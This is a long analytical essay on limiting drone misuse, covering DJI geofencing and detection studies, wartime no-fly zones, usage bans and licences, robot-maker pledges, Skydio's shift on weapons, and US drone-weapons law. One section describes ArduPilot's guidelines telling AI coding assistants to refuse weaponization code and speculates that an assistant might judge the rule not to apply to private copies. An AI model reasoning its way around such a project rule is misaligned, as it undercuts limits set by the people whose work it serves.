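Suppose the drone's position reading could be wrong by 5 metres, it is flying at 15 metres a second, the response takes one second and the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The margin is 5 + 15 × 1 + 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 5 + 15 + 22.5 = 42.5 metres. The last term is the braking distance, since the drone takes three seconds to stop and averages 7.5 metres a second while braking.

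Speed affects the margin most because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The same drone needs only 12.5 metres at 5 metres a second, but 65 metres at 20. Designers can therefore use a smaller margin if they slow the drone as it approaches a zone. A tailwind increases the margin needed because it raises the drone's speed over the ground. DJI's software alerted the pilot about 100 metres from an airport zone. At 15 metres a second, the drone would reach the 42.5-metre margin less than four seconds later.

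The margin also closes airspace that people are entitled to use. A margin of 42.5 metres adds about 9% to the closed area around a circular site with a radius of one kilometre, and more than doubles the closed area around a site with a radius of 100 metres.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed letting critical sites apply for drone restrictions that stay within their own property lines, according to sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026). If the proposal is adopted, a geofence around such a site would have to either start over the neighbours' land, where the restriction doesn't apply, or let a fast drone cross the property line before it stopped.

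The formula assumes the map is accurate. In Tampa, Florida, Wallace and colleagues found that DJI's warning circles around three downtown heliports were not always centred on the landing pads. A circle that is 50 metres out of place has no margin left on one side.

### DJI's zones before 2025

In January 2015 a DJI Phantom crashed on the White House grounds, and DJI soon announced an update that would stop its drones from taking off in a 15-mile zone around Washington. In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) compared the update to digital rights management, the software locks on films and music, and predicted that it would fail in the same ways. The comparison is fair for an owner determined to fly there, but less fair for a tourist who doesn't know that Washington is closed to drones and would give up when the motors didn't start.

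In November 2015 DJI launched a more flexible system called GEO. It used data from the start-up AirMap to add temporary restrictions, meant to keep drones away from forest fires and from stadiums during events. AECCafe's *DJI GO App Now Includes GEO Geofencing System*, which reproduces DJI's announcement, says the restrictions around wildfires would update automatically to protect firefighting aircraft.

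GEO also let some users unlock a zone themselves. An airline might want to inspect its own planes by drone, for example, which a permanent fence would prevent. To authorise a flight, the operator first registered with DJI using a phone number and a credit card, which left a record of who had unlocked the zone. The most sensitive zones stayed closed unless DJI agreed to open them. In its terms for unlocking, DJI (2019) asked for documents showing that the applicant had permission to fly there, and reserved the right to pass the information to the police.

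The system was voluntary throughout. In 2015, US Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled. Leswing quoted a lawyer who thought the industry's own efforts might hold off "draconian legislation". DJI stated in its 2019 terms that it had no obligation to keep anyone out of a sensitive area, so it remained free to change its policy.

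### What drone-detection studies found

The best measurements come from studies that recorded real flights and compared them with DJI's map. Wallace and colleagues put an AeroScope, a DJI receiver that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller, on a roof in Tampa for 19 days in February and March 2018. It logged 320 detections. After discarding records without a location and some from a period when the device was elsewhere, they had 258 detections of 77 drones. The zones overlap, so one detection can count in several rows:

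| Type of zone | What DJI's software did | Detections inside, out of 258 |
|---|---|---:|
| Warning | Showed a message | 227 (88%) |
| Enhanced Warning | Blocked flight until the pilot overrode the block in the app | 129 (50%) |
| Authorization | Blocked flight until the pilot unlocked the zone with a verified account | 2 (under 1%) |
| Restricted | Blocked flight unless DJI unlocked the zone | 0 |

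Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight in some way. The figures fit this conclusion, but Enhanced Warning Zones also blocked the flight until the pilot dismissed the block. The large drop in the table occurs where the pilot had to use a verified account. Having to identify themselves may have deterred pilots more than the block itself.

However, the study had no baseline. The receiver could not count the people who wanted to fly in a Restricted Zone and gave up, and nobody had measured how many drones flew there before DJI drew the zones. The zones also differ in size. If a Warning Zone covers most of a city centre, most flights there will be inside it even if the warnings deter some pilots.

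How strongly a count of zero supports the fence depends on how often drones would have entered Restricted Zones without it. Suppose each drone had a 2% chance of doing so. The chance that none of 77 drones did would be 0.98⁷⁷, or about 21%, so a count of zero would be weak evidence that the fence had stopped anyone. With a 5% chance for each drone, it would be 0.95⁷⁷, or about 2%, and a count of zero would be much stronger evidence. We can't tell from the study which rate is closer to the truth.

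The height data suggest the same conclusion as the zone data. US rules generally limit drones to 400 feet, but DJI's software did not enforce that limit, and at least 47 detections exceeded it. The software did enforce a limit of 1,640 feet, and the highest detection was at 1,606 feet. Again, few people may have wanted to fly above the enforced limit.

The study also covered only DJI drones, which then made up an estimated 72% of the market, because the AeroScope could not detect other brands. One flight could produce several records if buildings interrupted the signal, and 80 of the 258 records lasted zero seconds. Wallace and colleagues write that half the operators acknowledged a warning and flew on, but the researchers counted detections rather than operators and could not see what operators read on their screens. Some of the pilots may also have had permission to fly.

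The team repeated the study at Daytona Beach, whose airport has less traffic than Tampa's, for 13 days in May 2018. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the total as 192 flights. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reports that zones again did little to deter pilots unless they imposed restrictions. The agreement between the two cities is reassuring, but both studies used the same kind of receiver and neither had a baseline.

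ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a later FAA-funded study also led by Wallace, covered more flights. It analysed 5,171 in Indiana and Florida between November 2023 and November 2024, when DJI's American no-fly zones were still in force. Those zones did not keep every drone out of sensitive places. One flight started at a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute, Indiana, and passed over a federal prison and then a county jail. In July 2024 the team detected two DJI drones inside a temporary restriction for a VIP visit to Indianapolis. The team suspected that one belonged to the police and was more concerned about the other, which was badly placed for security work.

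These cases are hard to interpret because the researchers had no record of who had permission. They also don't show whether DJI's map contained the Indianapolis restriction. But they are a reason not to assume that DJI's decision caused every incursion since January 2025.

### Why DJI replaced its no-fly zones with warnings

DJI made the change in Europe first. DJI (2025) says it took effect in January 2024 in the UK and in EU countries with suitable official maps, such as Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025.

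On 13 January 2025 DJI began the same change in the United States. It replaced its own map with FAA data and turned its Restricted Zones into Enhanced Warning Zones. These zones have the same name as those in the Tampa study, but they only alert the pilot. The FAA told Hunterbrook Media that it did not require manufacturers to provide geofencing. European rules do require many drones to have geo-awareness, which warns the pilot but need not stop the flight.

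DJI's strongest reason was the delay caused by its own approval process. An operator could get immediate approval through LAANC, the FAA's automated system for flights near airports, and still have to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review. In *DJI's GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool*, DJI says this was hardest on emergency services. It is difficult to defend making a rescue team wait for a manufacturer in Shenzhen when the FAA has already given it permission to search for a missing child.

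DJI also said that its airport zones followed an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's maps, leaving pilots unsure where they could fly. The Tampa data support this. Four drones appeared to enter Tampa International Airport's controlled airspace, yet none of the 258 detections was in a DJI Restricted Zone, so the mismatch could also make the fence too lenient.

The official map also has gaps. DJI's zones had covered places such as power plants and prisons, while in July 2026 the FAA was still only proposing its new restrictions for critical sites, as sUAS News reported. A pilot who relies on official data may get no warning at some places where DJI used to block flights.

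DJI's last argument, that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, is legally correct, but it doesn't show that removing the fence is safe. Near Daytona Beach, ASSURE could match only 179 of 335 flights in the airport's controlled airspace to a LAANC approval, and in Terre Haute only 121 of 376. Some of the other flights may have had another kind of permission, but many pilots probably hadn't asked for any.

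DJI could also have responded to the first two complaints by improving the fence. In *Assessing Small UAS Operator Flight Behavior and Potential Interference with Aviation Operations*, Wallace, Haritos and Robbins (2018) had proposed building the fence on the FAA's own grid and putting an unlock code in each LAANC approval. A pilot with permission could then have taken off at once. This would have needed the FAA's cooperation, and agencies that fly under other kinds of approval would have needed codes too. Still, it would have dealt with the delays and the mismatched maps without opening the zones to everyone.

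### The critics and the collision over Los Angeles

Brendan Schulman, who had led the development of GEO as DJI's head of policy, was one of the sharpest critics. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and he worried most about pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions. He had seen DJI's internal workings, but he was also defending his own project. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that the change also removed geofencing from drones under 250 grams. DJI pointed to Remote ID as an enforcement tool, but drones this light do not always have to broadcast it.

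Under the old system, a careless pilot had to wait for a zone to unlock. DJI had treated this delay only as a drawback, but an article in Commercial UAV News noted that it gave police time to find the pilot and explain the rules before he took off. The author worked for a company that sells counter-drone equipment, which may gain business from DJI's decision, but the point is a good one.

Many critics mentioned a collision that had just happened. On 9 January 2025, a small DJI drone hit a Super Scooper, a water-dropping aircraft, while it was fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision damaged the wing and temporarily grounded the aircraft. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, the pilot admitted flying unsafely. A judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to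 pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025).

The collision happened four days before DJI withdrew the American zones, so the withdrawal cannot have caused it. It is better evidence that the old geofence was unreliable, since the FAA had closed the airspace around the fire and GEO was supposed to keep drones out of such areas. Hunterbrook Media quotes the trade site DroneXL's explanation that a new temporary zone works only if the drone receives fresh data before the flight. This drone may not have received that data, but the court case was about the pilot's conduct, not the geofence.

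Figures from Dedrone, which sells drone detection, also show how much the old geofence missed. Dedrone counted more than 12,600 drones violating no-fly zones around American events in 2024, 8% more than in 2023, according to Commercial UAV News. The geofence was in force in both years. Some of the drones may have come from other manufacturers, and a growing network of sensors would find more violations even if pilots committed no more of them.

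ASSURE predicts that incursions will increase now that the fence has gone. This is plausible, but ASSURE finished collecting data before the change. DJI says there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe, but gives no figures. Because European countries lost the fence at different times, someone with drone detectors near airports could have compared Germany, which lost it in January 2024, with a country that kept it for another year. A rise in incursions only in Germany would have been much better evidence than the Tampa table.

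### No-fly zones in wartime

DJI has also reportedly used its geofencing against the Islamic State. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (April 2017) described new no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria. IBTimes UK dates the zones to 25–27 February, during the battle for Mosul. Kevin Finisterre of the company Department 13 had mapped them.

IBTimes UK inferred from the map and the timing that the United States and NATO might have put pressure on DJI. There is no good measurement of the zones' effect. The group's drone use grew in 2017, but it might have grown more without the zones. The zones covered civilian areas as well as air bases, so they would also have grounded DJI drones flown by journalists or aid workers.

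In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to DJI that Russian forces were using its products to guide missiles. According to The Independent, he asked for a more selective restriction, under which the company would deactivate drones in Ukraine that their owners had bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. Fortune (2022) reported that he also said the Russians were using AeroScope, the receiver from the Tampa study, to find Ukrainian drone pilots and attack them. DJI rejected the accusations and said in its reply, which DroneXL (2022) published, that it designed all its products for civilian use.

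DJI said it could not deactivate individual drones, but it offered to put a geofence around Ukraine. This would not have given Fedorov what he wanted, because a geofence works by location and would have grounded both sides' drones. Ukraine, which had asked for help, was probably relying on DJI drones at least as much as Russia was, so an effective fence could have hurt it. Finnish volunteers had just delivered 140 of the drones to the Ukrainian military for reconnaissance.

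DJI doubted that the new zone would be effective. Bateman's *Drone maker DJI halts sales in Russia and Ukraine citing anti-war stance* quotes the company's European spokeswoman, Barbara Stelzner, who said that geofencing was "not foolproof" and that the zone would not take effect on drones that did not receive the update. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine the following month. The episode weakens the case for using geofencing to stop military use. A manufacturer can geofence a whole country, but it can't make sure that every drone already there receives the update, and it can't apply the restriction to only one army.

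### Careless pilots and deliberate attackers

In peacetime, a geofence is most useful against people who don't know or don't think about the rules. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a 26-year-old Texan who wanted to film a church in Houston and now faces charges. A geofence might have prevented his drone from taking off, if the maker had fitted one and its map had included the restriction.

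Geofencing software compares the drone's position with a map of restricted zones, so it responds the same way whatever the flight is for and whether the drone carries a camera or explosives. If the agronomist's wheat field lies beside an airport, a strict fence will ground her drone even if she has permission to fly, unless someone unlocks the zone. Geofencing would not stop someone from attacking a street market outside the mapped zones.

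Geofencing more places would help only up to a point. It can protect some of the guarded targets that attract plotters, such as power stations, because they are fixed. But politicians move around, and every drone nearby would have to receive a temporary zone for each visit in time. Banning drones wherever a crowd might gather would leave little room for ordinary flying.

Many drones have no manufacturer's fence in the first place, because their owners built them around an open autopilot.

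Prison smuggling falls between carelessness and a skilled attack. Smugglers mean to break the law, but prisons are easy to map, and a smuggler may have no skills beyond flying a shop-bought drone. A geofence that blocked the flight could have stopped some of these smugglers, whereas a warning gives them no new information.

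## Usage terms, licences and pledges

A contract can restrict the purposes a drone is used for, which geofences and firmware signatures cannot do. A manufacturer that doesn't want its drones used for violence can forbid such use in its terms of sale, its dealer agreements or a public promise. These bans are easy to write and hardly affect honest customers, but software doesn't enforce them, so people have to notice a breach and be able to act on it.

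### How a ban is meant to work

For a usage ban to work, the company has to tell the user about it and the user has to accept it. Somebody then has to detect any breach, and the company has to impose a sanction the user would mind.

A firm that buys a Skydio drone to survey crops accepts Skydio's published terms for business customers simply by acquiring or using the drone. The terms forbid using it "as a weapon, or part of a weapons system", with an exception for lawful government actions. Skydio can suspend the firm's account if it suspects a breach. If the firm has broken the terms, Skydio can end the contract, charge the remaining subscription fees and deactivate the drone's software, which may make the aircraft unusable.

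Detection is the weakest step. Skydio's cloud services collect technical data such as battery status and temperatures, which probably wouldn't reveal a weapon. Some of its drones can also work offline. *Dual-use tech*, a profile of the company by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the military X10D as needing no network.

A low chance of detection makes even a severe sanction weak:

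expected cost of a breach = chance of detection × cost of the sanction

Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, put the price of a basic X10 drone at about $15,000 in a June 2026 interview with The Verge, *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*. Suppose, for illustration, that Skydio detected one breach in 50 and deactivated the drone each time. The expected cost of a breach would be 0.02 × $15,000 = $300. A surveying firm would probably comply anyway, because it has little to gain from arming a drone and could damage its reputation. Someone planning a one-way attack already expects to destroy the drone and risks many years in prison, so the threat of deactivation would not deter him.

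Lawsuits have similar limits. The manufacturer has to find the customer and prove the breach, and its financial loss may be small even if the victims' losses are terrible. A contract also normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so it would not bind someone who stole the drone. Skydio requires anyone who sells a drone to get the buyer's agreement to its software licence, but the company may never learn of the sale.

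These terms still help a company that wants to act. It can refuse repairs or cut off a suspicious customer without waiting for a criminal conviction, and the customer can't easily claim breach of contract.

### DJI and its dealers

DJI sells to far more people than Skydio does, often through dealers, so it depends on other companies to apply its policy. In a statement updated in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, DJI (2022) said it did not market or sell its products for military use and opposed attempts to attach weapons to them. It also refused to modify products for military use, or to provide after-sales service for any it had identified as being used by militaries.

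DJI's dealers had agreed not to sell to customers who "clearly plan" to use the drones for military purposes. DJI said it would end its relationship with any dealer that could not keep to this. But a dealer can easily miss a military buyer under that standard. For example, a wholesaler who orders 30 drones for resale does not reveal any military plans, unlike a customer who orders the same number and asks about dropping explosives.

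On 26 April 2022, DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine and contractually barred dealers from selling to either country or for combat use. The country ban was easier to apply than the earlier rule, because a dealer can check a delivery address much more easily than a customer's intentions. It still didn't apply to buyers in third countries who sent the drones on.

In April 2023 the United States sanctioned Aeromotus, a drone dealer in the United Arab Emirates. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Russian Financial Facilitators and Sanctions Evaders Around the World* (2023), Aeromotus was an authorized DJI dealer and had sent several shipments of DJI technology, including quadcopters, to Russian importers since the war began. DJI replied that it had done no business with Aeromotus since December 2022.

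Both accounts may be largely right, since Aeromotus could have shipped the drones while it was still a dealer, which it remained for about seven months after DJI's ban. But the Treasury didn't date the shipments, so some or all may have preceded the ban, and DJI didn't explain in its reply why the relationship had ended. We therefore can't tell whether DJI dropped Aeromotus for breaking its rules or for some other reason.

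The Treasury added that Russia's military had used the same brand of drone against Ukraine. It did not trace any drone from Aeromotus to the front, and Russian forces could have bought theirs elsewhere. The case still shows that DJI's ban was much weaker than government sanctions, because DJI could stop supplying Aeromotus but the Treasury could prohibit Americans from doing business with it.

DJI's policy did not keep Chinese drones out of the war. Privacy International reports that Ukraine's military now depends largely on off-the-shelf Chinese drones and parts, partly because Ukrainians found American drones expensive and hard to repair. The halt in sales may have raised prices or delayed deliveries, but these effects would be hard to separate from those of the enormous wartime demand for drones. Losing DJI's repair service is also a mild sanction for an army, which can train its own mechanics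 and replace lost aircraft.

### ArduPilot's developers and users

The volunteers who maintain ArduPilot have a clear policy against weapons, but it applies to the software's developers, not its users. Under the code of conduct ArduPilot (2018) adopted, developers pledge not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems that run the software. If they have reason to think a vehicle may serve as a weapon, they should try to find out what the work is for. They may not change the code to support weapons, or knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run it, even when they aren't representing the project.

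Notice and acceptance work well for ArduPilot because anyone who joins its development team accepts the code of conduct. Violations are harder to detect, since many useful features look the same whatever their purpose. In a discussion on the project's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, one participant was uneasy that ArduPilot supported dropping bags of flour or fruit, because a weapon could use the same function, and had become selective about whom to help.

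If the maintainers discover a breach, they can reject the developer's contributions or ban the developer from the project, but unlike DJI, they have no developer keys to revoke. A member of the development team wrote in the same discussion that ArduPilot was being used as a weapon in numerous conflicts and that the team could do little except refuse support and publicity. Ukraine's later use of the software in Operation Spiderweb showed that such a refusal does little to hinder a capable intelligence service.

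The community disagrees on whether all such uses are wrong. Another participant defended the use of ArduPilot drones to protect civilians, arguing that people have a right to freedom and sovereignty. A ban on weapons would either have to cover those drones too or require the maintainers to decide which side of each war deserved an exception.

### Why an open licence can't ban weapons

ArduPilot's licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets users run the program for any purpose without having to accept the licence. Its main conditions apply when someone passes the software on. For example, a company that sells drones with a modified version of ArduPilot has to offer its customers the modified source code. An army that modifies ArduPilot for its own use generally has no such duty. A company that sells armed drones can comply with the GPL by sharing its code.

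The maintainers couldn't simply add a sentence forbidding weapons, because the GPL doesn't allow distributors to impose further restrictions on the rights it grants, and recipients may remove any that are added. A licence with such a ban would also fail the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Definition*. Its sixth criterion forbids restrictions on using a program in a particular field, and gives business and genetic research as examples.

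The Open Source Initiative explains this criterion mainly as a way to prevent licences that exclude commercial users. It also makes it easier to combine software from many authors. The computer on the agronomist's thistle-hunting drone may contain hundreds of separate packages. If each author could ban uses they disliked, she would have to check her work against hundreds of lists of banned uses. An author who opposed herbicides might forbid the job she bought the drone for. Companies that redistributed the software would also have to pass on every ban, including any that contradicted one another.

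Some programmers think these drawbacks are worth accepting. In 2019 the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke released the Hippocratic License, which lets people use software only if they respect human rights standards. Under an ethical-use licence like this, someone who copies the code outside the permitted uses may infringe copyright even without an agreement with the author, which is an advantage over an ordinary sales contract. The author might then be able to sue a supplier of armed drones who had downloaded the code from a stranger.

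An author who bans military use gives up much of what makes open software useful. Other programmers can't combine the code with GPL software and distribute the result, because the GPL forbids the extra restriction. A university's lawyers may also tell a laboratory to avoid the code because they aren't sure what the ban covers, such as whether a drone that finds landmines for an army counts as military use. The ban could therefore deter a careful laboratory without stopping an armed group that ignores the licence.

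Licence terms are especially hard to enforce against governments. In the United States, a copyright owner can generally sue the federal government for money but cannot get a court to order it to stop the infringement. A foreign intelligence service may be beyond the reach of the courts altogether.

Switching to an ethical-use licence would also be hard for ArduPilot. Its maintainers would probably need permission from every contributor who still owned part of the code, and the versions already published would remain available under the GPL. Anyone who objected to the ban could continue development from the last GPL version. An ethical-use licence makes more sense for new software that has few authors and no close substitute.

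### Instructions to AI assistants

ArduPilot has recently extended its policy to AI assistants that write code. In *AI Contribution Guidelines for ArduPilot*, a file in its repository, the project instructs tools such as ChatGPT and Claude never to generate code that supports weaponization and to refuse to help with contributions that violate the code of conduct. Contributors must disclose any AI-written code they submit and remain fully responsible for it.

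This instruction could influence work that the maintainers never see. Many coding assistants read such files when they start work on a project, and every full copy of the repository includes the file. An assistant helping someone modify a private copy might therefore read the instruction.

The file's effect depends on the assistant, though. ArduPilot wrote the guidelines for contributions to the project, so an assistant might reasonably conclude that they don't apply to private changes. The licence also doesn't require the owner of a private copy to keep the file. Even an assistant that takes the ban seriously can't always tell a weapons project from a survey. The instruction is worth having because it takes almost no effort to include, but it serves more to remind assistants of the ban than to enforce it.

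### Holybro's sales policy

Companies that sell the hardware open software runs on can refuse customers, which open software projects cannot do. Holybro, which makes flight controllers for open autopilots, has a stricter policy than DJI's in some respects. Under its *Code of Conduct*, Holybro does not sell products for integration into weapons, systems that identify targets, or military drones. The restriction on military drones covers unarmed scouting drones as well as armed ones.

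Holybro also refuses sales to people or organisations in Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Cuba, Syria and Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. Customers must acknowledge the restrictions before buying, so it is clearer that they have seen and accepted them than it would be with terms they may never open.

After that, Holybro has much the same problem as DJI, because the buyer's own description may be the only evidence of what he is building. If Holybro refuses to sell to him, he can buy another company's board. The policy probably works best against customers who are open about working for an army, including those whose work is lawful.

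### The robot makers' pledge

Companies can also pledge not to weaponise their products. Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics did so in October 2022, in the same open letter that called for regulation. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* gives the text. None of the six is known mainly for drones, but they faced the same problem with ground robots. Members of the public had already armed some of these and filmed them.

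The signatories promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support others who did. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They acknowledged a commercial motive, saying that armed robots would damage public trust in the products they wanted to sell.

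The letter has an easily misunderstood exception. The companies wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Read literally, this means they were not criticising the weapons states already had. It doesn't permit an army to put a gun on one of the signatories' robots, although a company looking for a way out of the pledge might try to read it that way.

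The pledge is weakest on sanctions. The letter created no body to investigate complaints and set no penalty for a company that abandoned its commitment. A signatory that broke the pledge would face bad publicity and perhaps anger from the other five.

Boston Dynamics has put the promise into its contracts. The current lease for Spot, its four-legged robot, forbids customers to use it "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon", with no exception for governments. The company still works with armies, but says they use its robots only without weapons, for jobs such as inspecting dangerous places and moving supplies. *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* states that the company discusses intended uses with prospective customers.

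Leasing a robot gives the manufacturer stronger sanctions than selling it would. Under the *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), Boston Dynamics keeps ownership of the robot, and customers cannot sublet it without permission. If the company receives credible information that a customer intends to break an important term, it can cancel the lease, take back the robot wherever it is, and demand all the rent still due. The lease normally rules out claims for indirect losses, but not when a customer breaks the weapons clause.

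Boston Dynamics may inspect a leased robot, but only after ten days' written notice, which gives a dishonest customer time to remove a weapon. It has less power over robots it has sold. In 2020 an executive told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that the company could void the warranty, refuse repairs and not renew the software licence, which would eventually deactivate the robot. The executive also gave one example of a customer the company had turned away, who wanted Spot for a haunted house. The Robot Report's *Spot commercial availability a milestone for quadrupeds* predicted that the conditions of sale would be very hard to enforce.

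Open Robotics' pledge is harder to enforce than Boston Dynamics' because its main products are open-source programs for building and simulating robots. Open Robotics can refuse to help a weapons project, but the project's developers can use the programs without its permission. ArduPilot's code of conduct has the same limitation.

Unitree, a Chinese company that sells robot dogs for much less than Boston Dynamics, has a less reassuring record. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers at an exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that resembled a Unitree model. The footage didn't show how the army got the robot or who fitted the rifle, so it doesn't prove that Unitree broke its promise not to arm its robots. But a manufacturer can keep that promise and still see its robots armed if it sells them widely and does little to control resale.

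### Skydio's change of position

Skydio's record shows how a pledge can weaken without the company withdrawing it. In 2019 Bry told Murison that Skydio was "not going to be in the business of building weapons" and was not interested in weaponizing its products in any form. He already planned to work with armed forces, but to supply them with information. In July 2020 Skydio published a set of principles, in which it wrote "We will not put weapons on our drones" and said it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons.

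The US Army then armed Skydio drones itself. According to Privacy International, it has experimented with grenades on one Skydio model since at least February 2023. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) adds that soldiers in Germany later dropped live grenades from an X10D in a test. Some people at Skydio wanted the company to stop the experiments, but Bry decided that it was not the company's place to do so.

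Bry explained why in his interview with The Verge, admitting that he had "gotten some things wrong" because the company's earlier statements had led people inside and outside it to believe that it would prevent the military from arming its drones. In its 2020 principles, Skydio had promised not to put weapons on its drones. Soldiers fitted the weapons in the Army's tests, so DroneXL slightly overstates the case when it calls the tests exactly what the principles had ruled out. But few readers of the promise would have expected Skydio to accept such tests. Bry did not withdraw the promise to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the principles were still on Skydio's website in November 2026.

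One of Bry's arguments is that soldiers are better placed than engineers in Silicon Valley to choose their tools, because soldiers risk their lives and answer to elected leaders. Skydio had made a similar point when it announced its principles, writing that private industry should not be "the final arbiter of appropriate conduct" and that governments of free societies had a critical role. The argument is reasonable for a democracy's own army, but harder to apply to all of Skydio's customers. According to Privacy International, these include about two dozen allied armed forces, which American voters can't hold to account.

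Bry also argues that bans in usage terms cause what he calls adverse selection, driving away responsible users and leaving the dangerous ones. He expects the US military's lawyers to read a ban and follow it, so the military may not buy the drone, but he expects terrorists and hostile states to ignore the ban and buy or hack the drone anyway. He therefore thinks companies that draw strict lines end up "on the wrong side of moral questions" more often than not.

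He is right that a ban has more effect on people who respect contracts. But this doesn't show that the ban is useless, because those may be the people it is meant to influence. If a company thinks an army shouldn't arm its drones, an army that reads the terms and buys elsewhere has done what the company wanted. The company loses a sale, and the army may still get an armed drone from a competitor, but the company hasn't contributed to it. Adverse selection doesn't settle whether this is worthwhile, which depends on what one thinks of the army's purpose.

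Skydio's own terms are also hard to reconcile with a general case against bans. The company still forbids private customers to use its drones as weapons, even though a terrorist would ignore the clause, presumably to have grounds for cutting off a customer and a defence if something goes wrong. Those reasons would apply to government customers too. Skydio has a financial interest in treating them differently. According to Privacy International, more than half of its scheduled bookings came from defence customers by 2024, though Bry says defence has since become a shrinking share of a growing business. DroneXL considers his position both defensible and self-serving, which seems fair.

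The Verge's interviewer, Nilay Patel, compared Skydio with Anthropic, which has set limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. Bry said that the principle was the same for hardware as for software, but the two differ in how a company can enforce its terms. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse individual requests, while Skydio has few ways to detect what a soldier has attached to a drone that works offline.

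The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, was more worried about the police. It argued the same month that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on laws passed by elected officials. EFF took Bry's remarks as a sign that Skydio would not restrict how customers used their drones. That reads too much into an answer about the military, and the weapons clause still applies to private customers. But the clause exempts "lawful government actions", not just military ones, so a police force that could lawfully arm a drone could do so without breaking Skydio's terms. More than 700 American public safety agencies use Skydio's products, according to Privacy International.

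EFF wants legislators to act rather than rely on companies' goodwill. Public pressure has worked at least once without a new law, when a national backlash led Axon, the maker of the Taser and an investor in Skydio, to pause its plan for Taser-carrying drones in schools.

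## Aviation and weapons law on arming, identifying and altering drones

Unlike usage terms, which bind only the people who accept them, a drone law applies to anyone who flies in the country. Governments have mostly regulated what a drone carries, where it flies and whether it identifies itself. A few rules, especially in China, also require limits in the drone's software.

Drone laws also differ in whom they bind. In the thistle finder example, a company built the aircraft, a developer wrote the program, and the agronomist flies the aircraft. Aviation law gives duties to the company and the agronomist, but mostly none to the developer unless he also makes or flies drones.

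### Arming a drone

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" in the United States without authorization from the head of the FAA. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) explains that "dangerous weapon" covers anything that is used to kill or badly injure someone, or could easily do so. Its examples include guns, bombs and fireworks, so an item can count even if it is not sold as a weapon.

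The ban in section 363 covers only the person who operates the drone. It does not forbid building, keeping or selling an armed drone, although the FAA warned that other laws on weapons and hazardous materials might apply to operators and manufacturers. Section 363 also doesn't mention software. A developer can write a program that opens a payload release over a chosen point without violating it, and farmers and rescue teams have good uses for such a program.

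Inspectors can rarely see from a distance what a small drone is carrying, so they rely on witnesses, wreckage or what operators themselves make public. The teenager who filmed his drone firing a handgun did so in 2015, before the ban. If someone posted the same video today, it would provide most of the FAA's evidence against them.

In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice asked Congress for a much tougher law. It wrote that the maximum sanction for a fatal attack with an armed drone was $25,000, but that is the maximum only under section 363. Killing someone with a drone is still homicide, and bombs are illegal whether or not a drone carries them. The Department's complaint that federal drone crimes were fragmentary was better founded, because someone caught with an armed drone before flying it might not have broken the drone law at all.

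The proposal, which did not become law, would have made it a crime to arm a drone, or to possess, produce or transfer an armed one, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. The maximum would have risen to 20 years if anyone was hurt or any property damaged, and to life imprisonment or death if someone died. The proposal also covered a pilot crashing an unarmed drone into a person or building. It exempted property damage in hobbyist drone-fighting competitions where the owners had consented.

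In December 2025 Congress took a different approach in the SAFER SKIES Act, which lengthens sentences for other crimes when the offender used a drone. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *§124n–1 Penalties*, if someone convicted of a felony knowingly operated a drone during the crime or to further it, the maximum prison term doubles or rises by five years, whichever is less:

new maximum = the smaller of 2 × old maximum and old maximum + 5 years

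A three-year maximum therefore becomes six years, and a 20-year maximum becomes 25. Using a drone to get a banned item to a prisoner adds five years. Congress also told the commission that writes federal sentencing guidelines to raise the offence level by at least six where the longer maximum applies and by at least four in other drone cases. A six-level increase roughly doubles the recommended sentence for many crimes.

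These changes took effect in January 2026. They don't affect someone who only flies an armed drone, because the longer maximum requires a felony beyond operating the drone, and section 363 carries only a civil penalty. They probably matter most to smugglers, who can weigh a few more years in prison against their profits, whereas someone plotting a murder already faces a life sentence. The longer maximum also applies only to people who operated a drone, so prosecutors would have to charge a programmer who knowingly helped under ordinary accomplice law.

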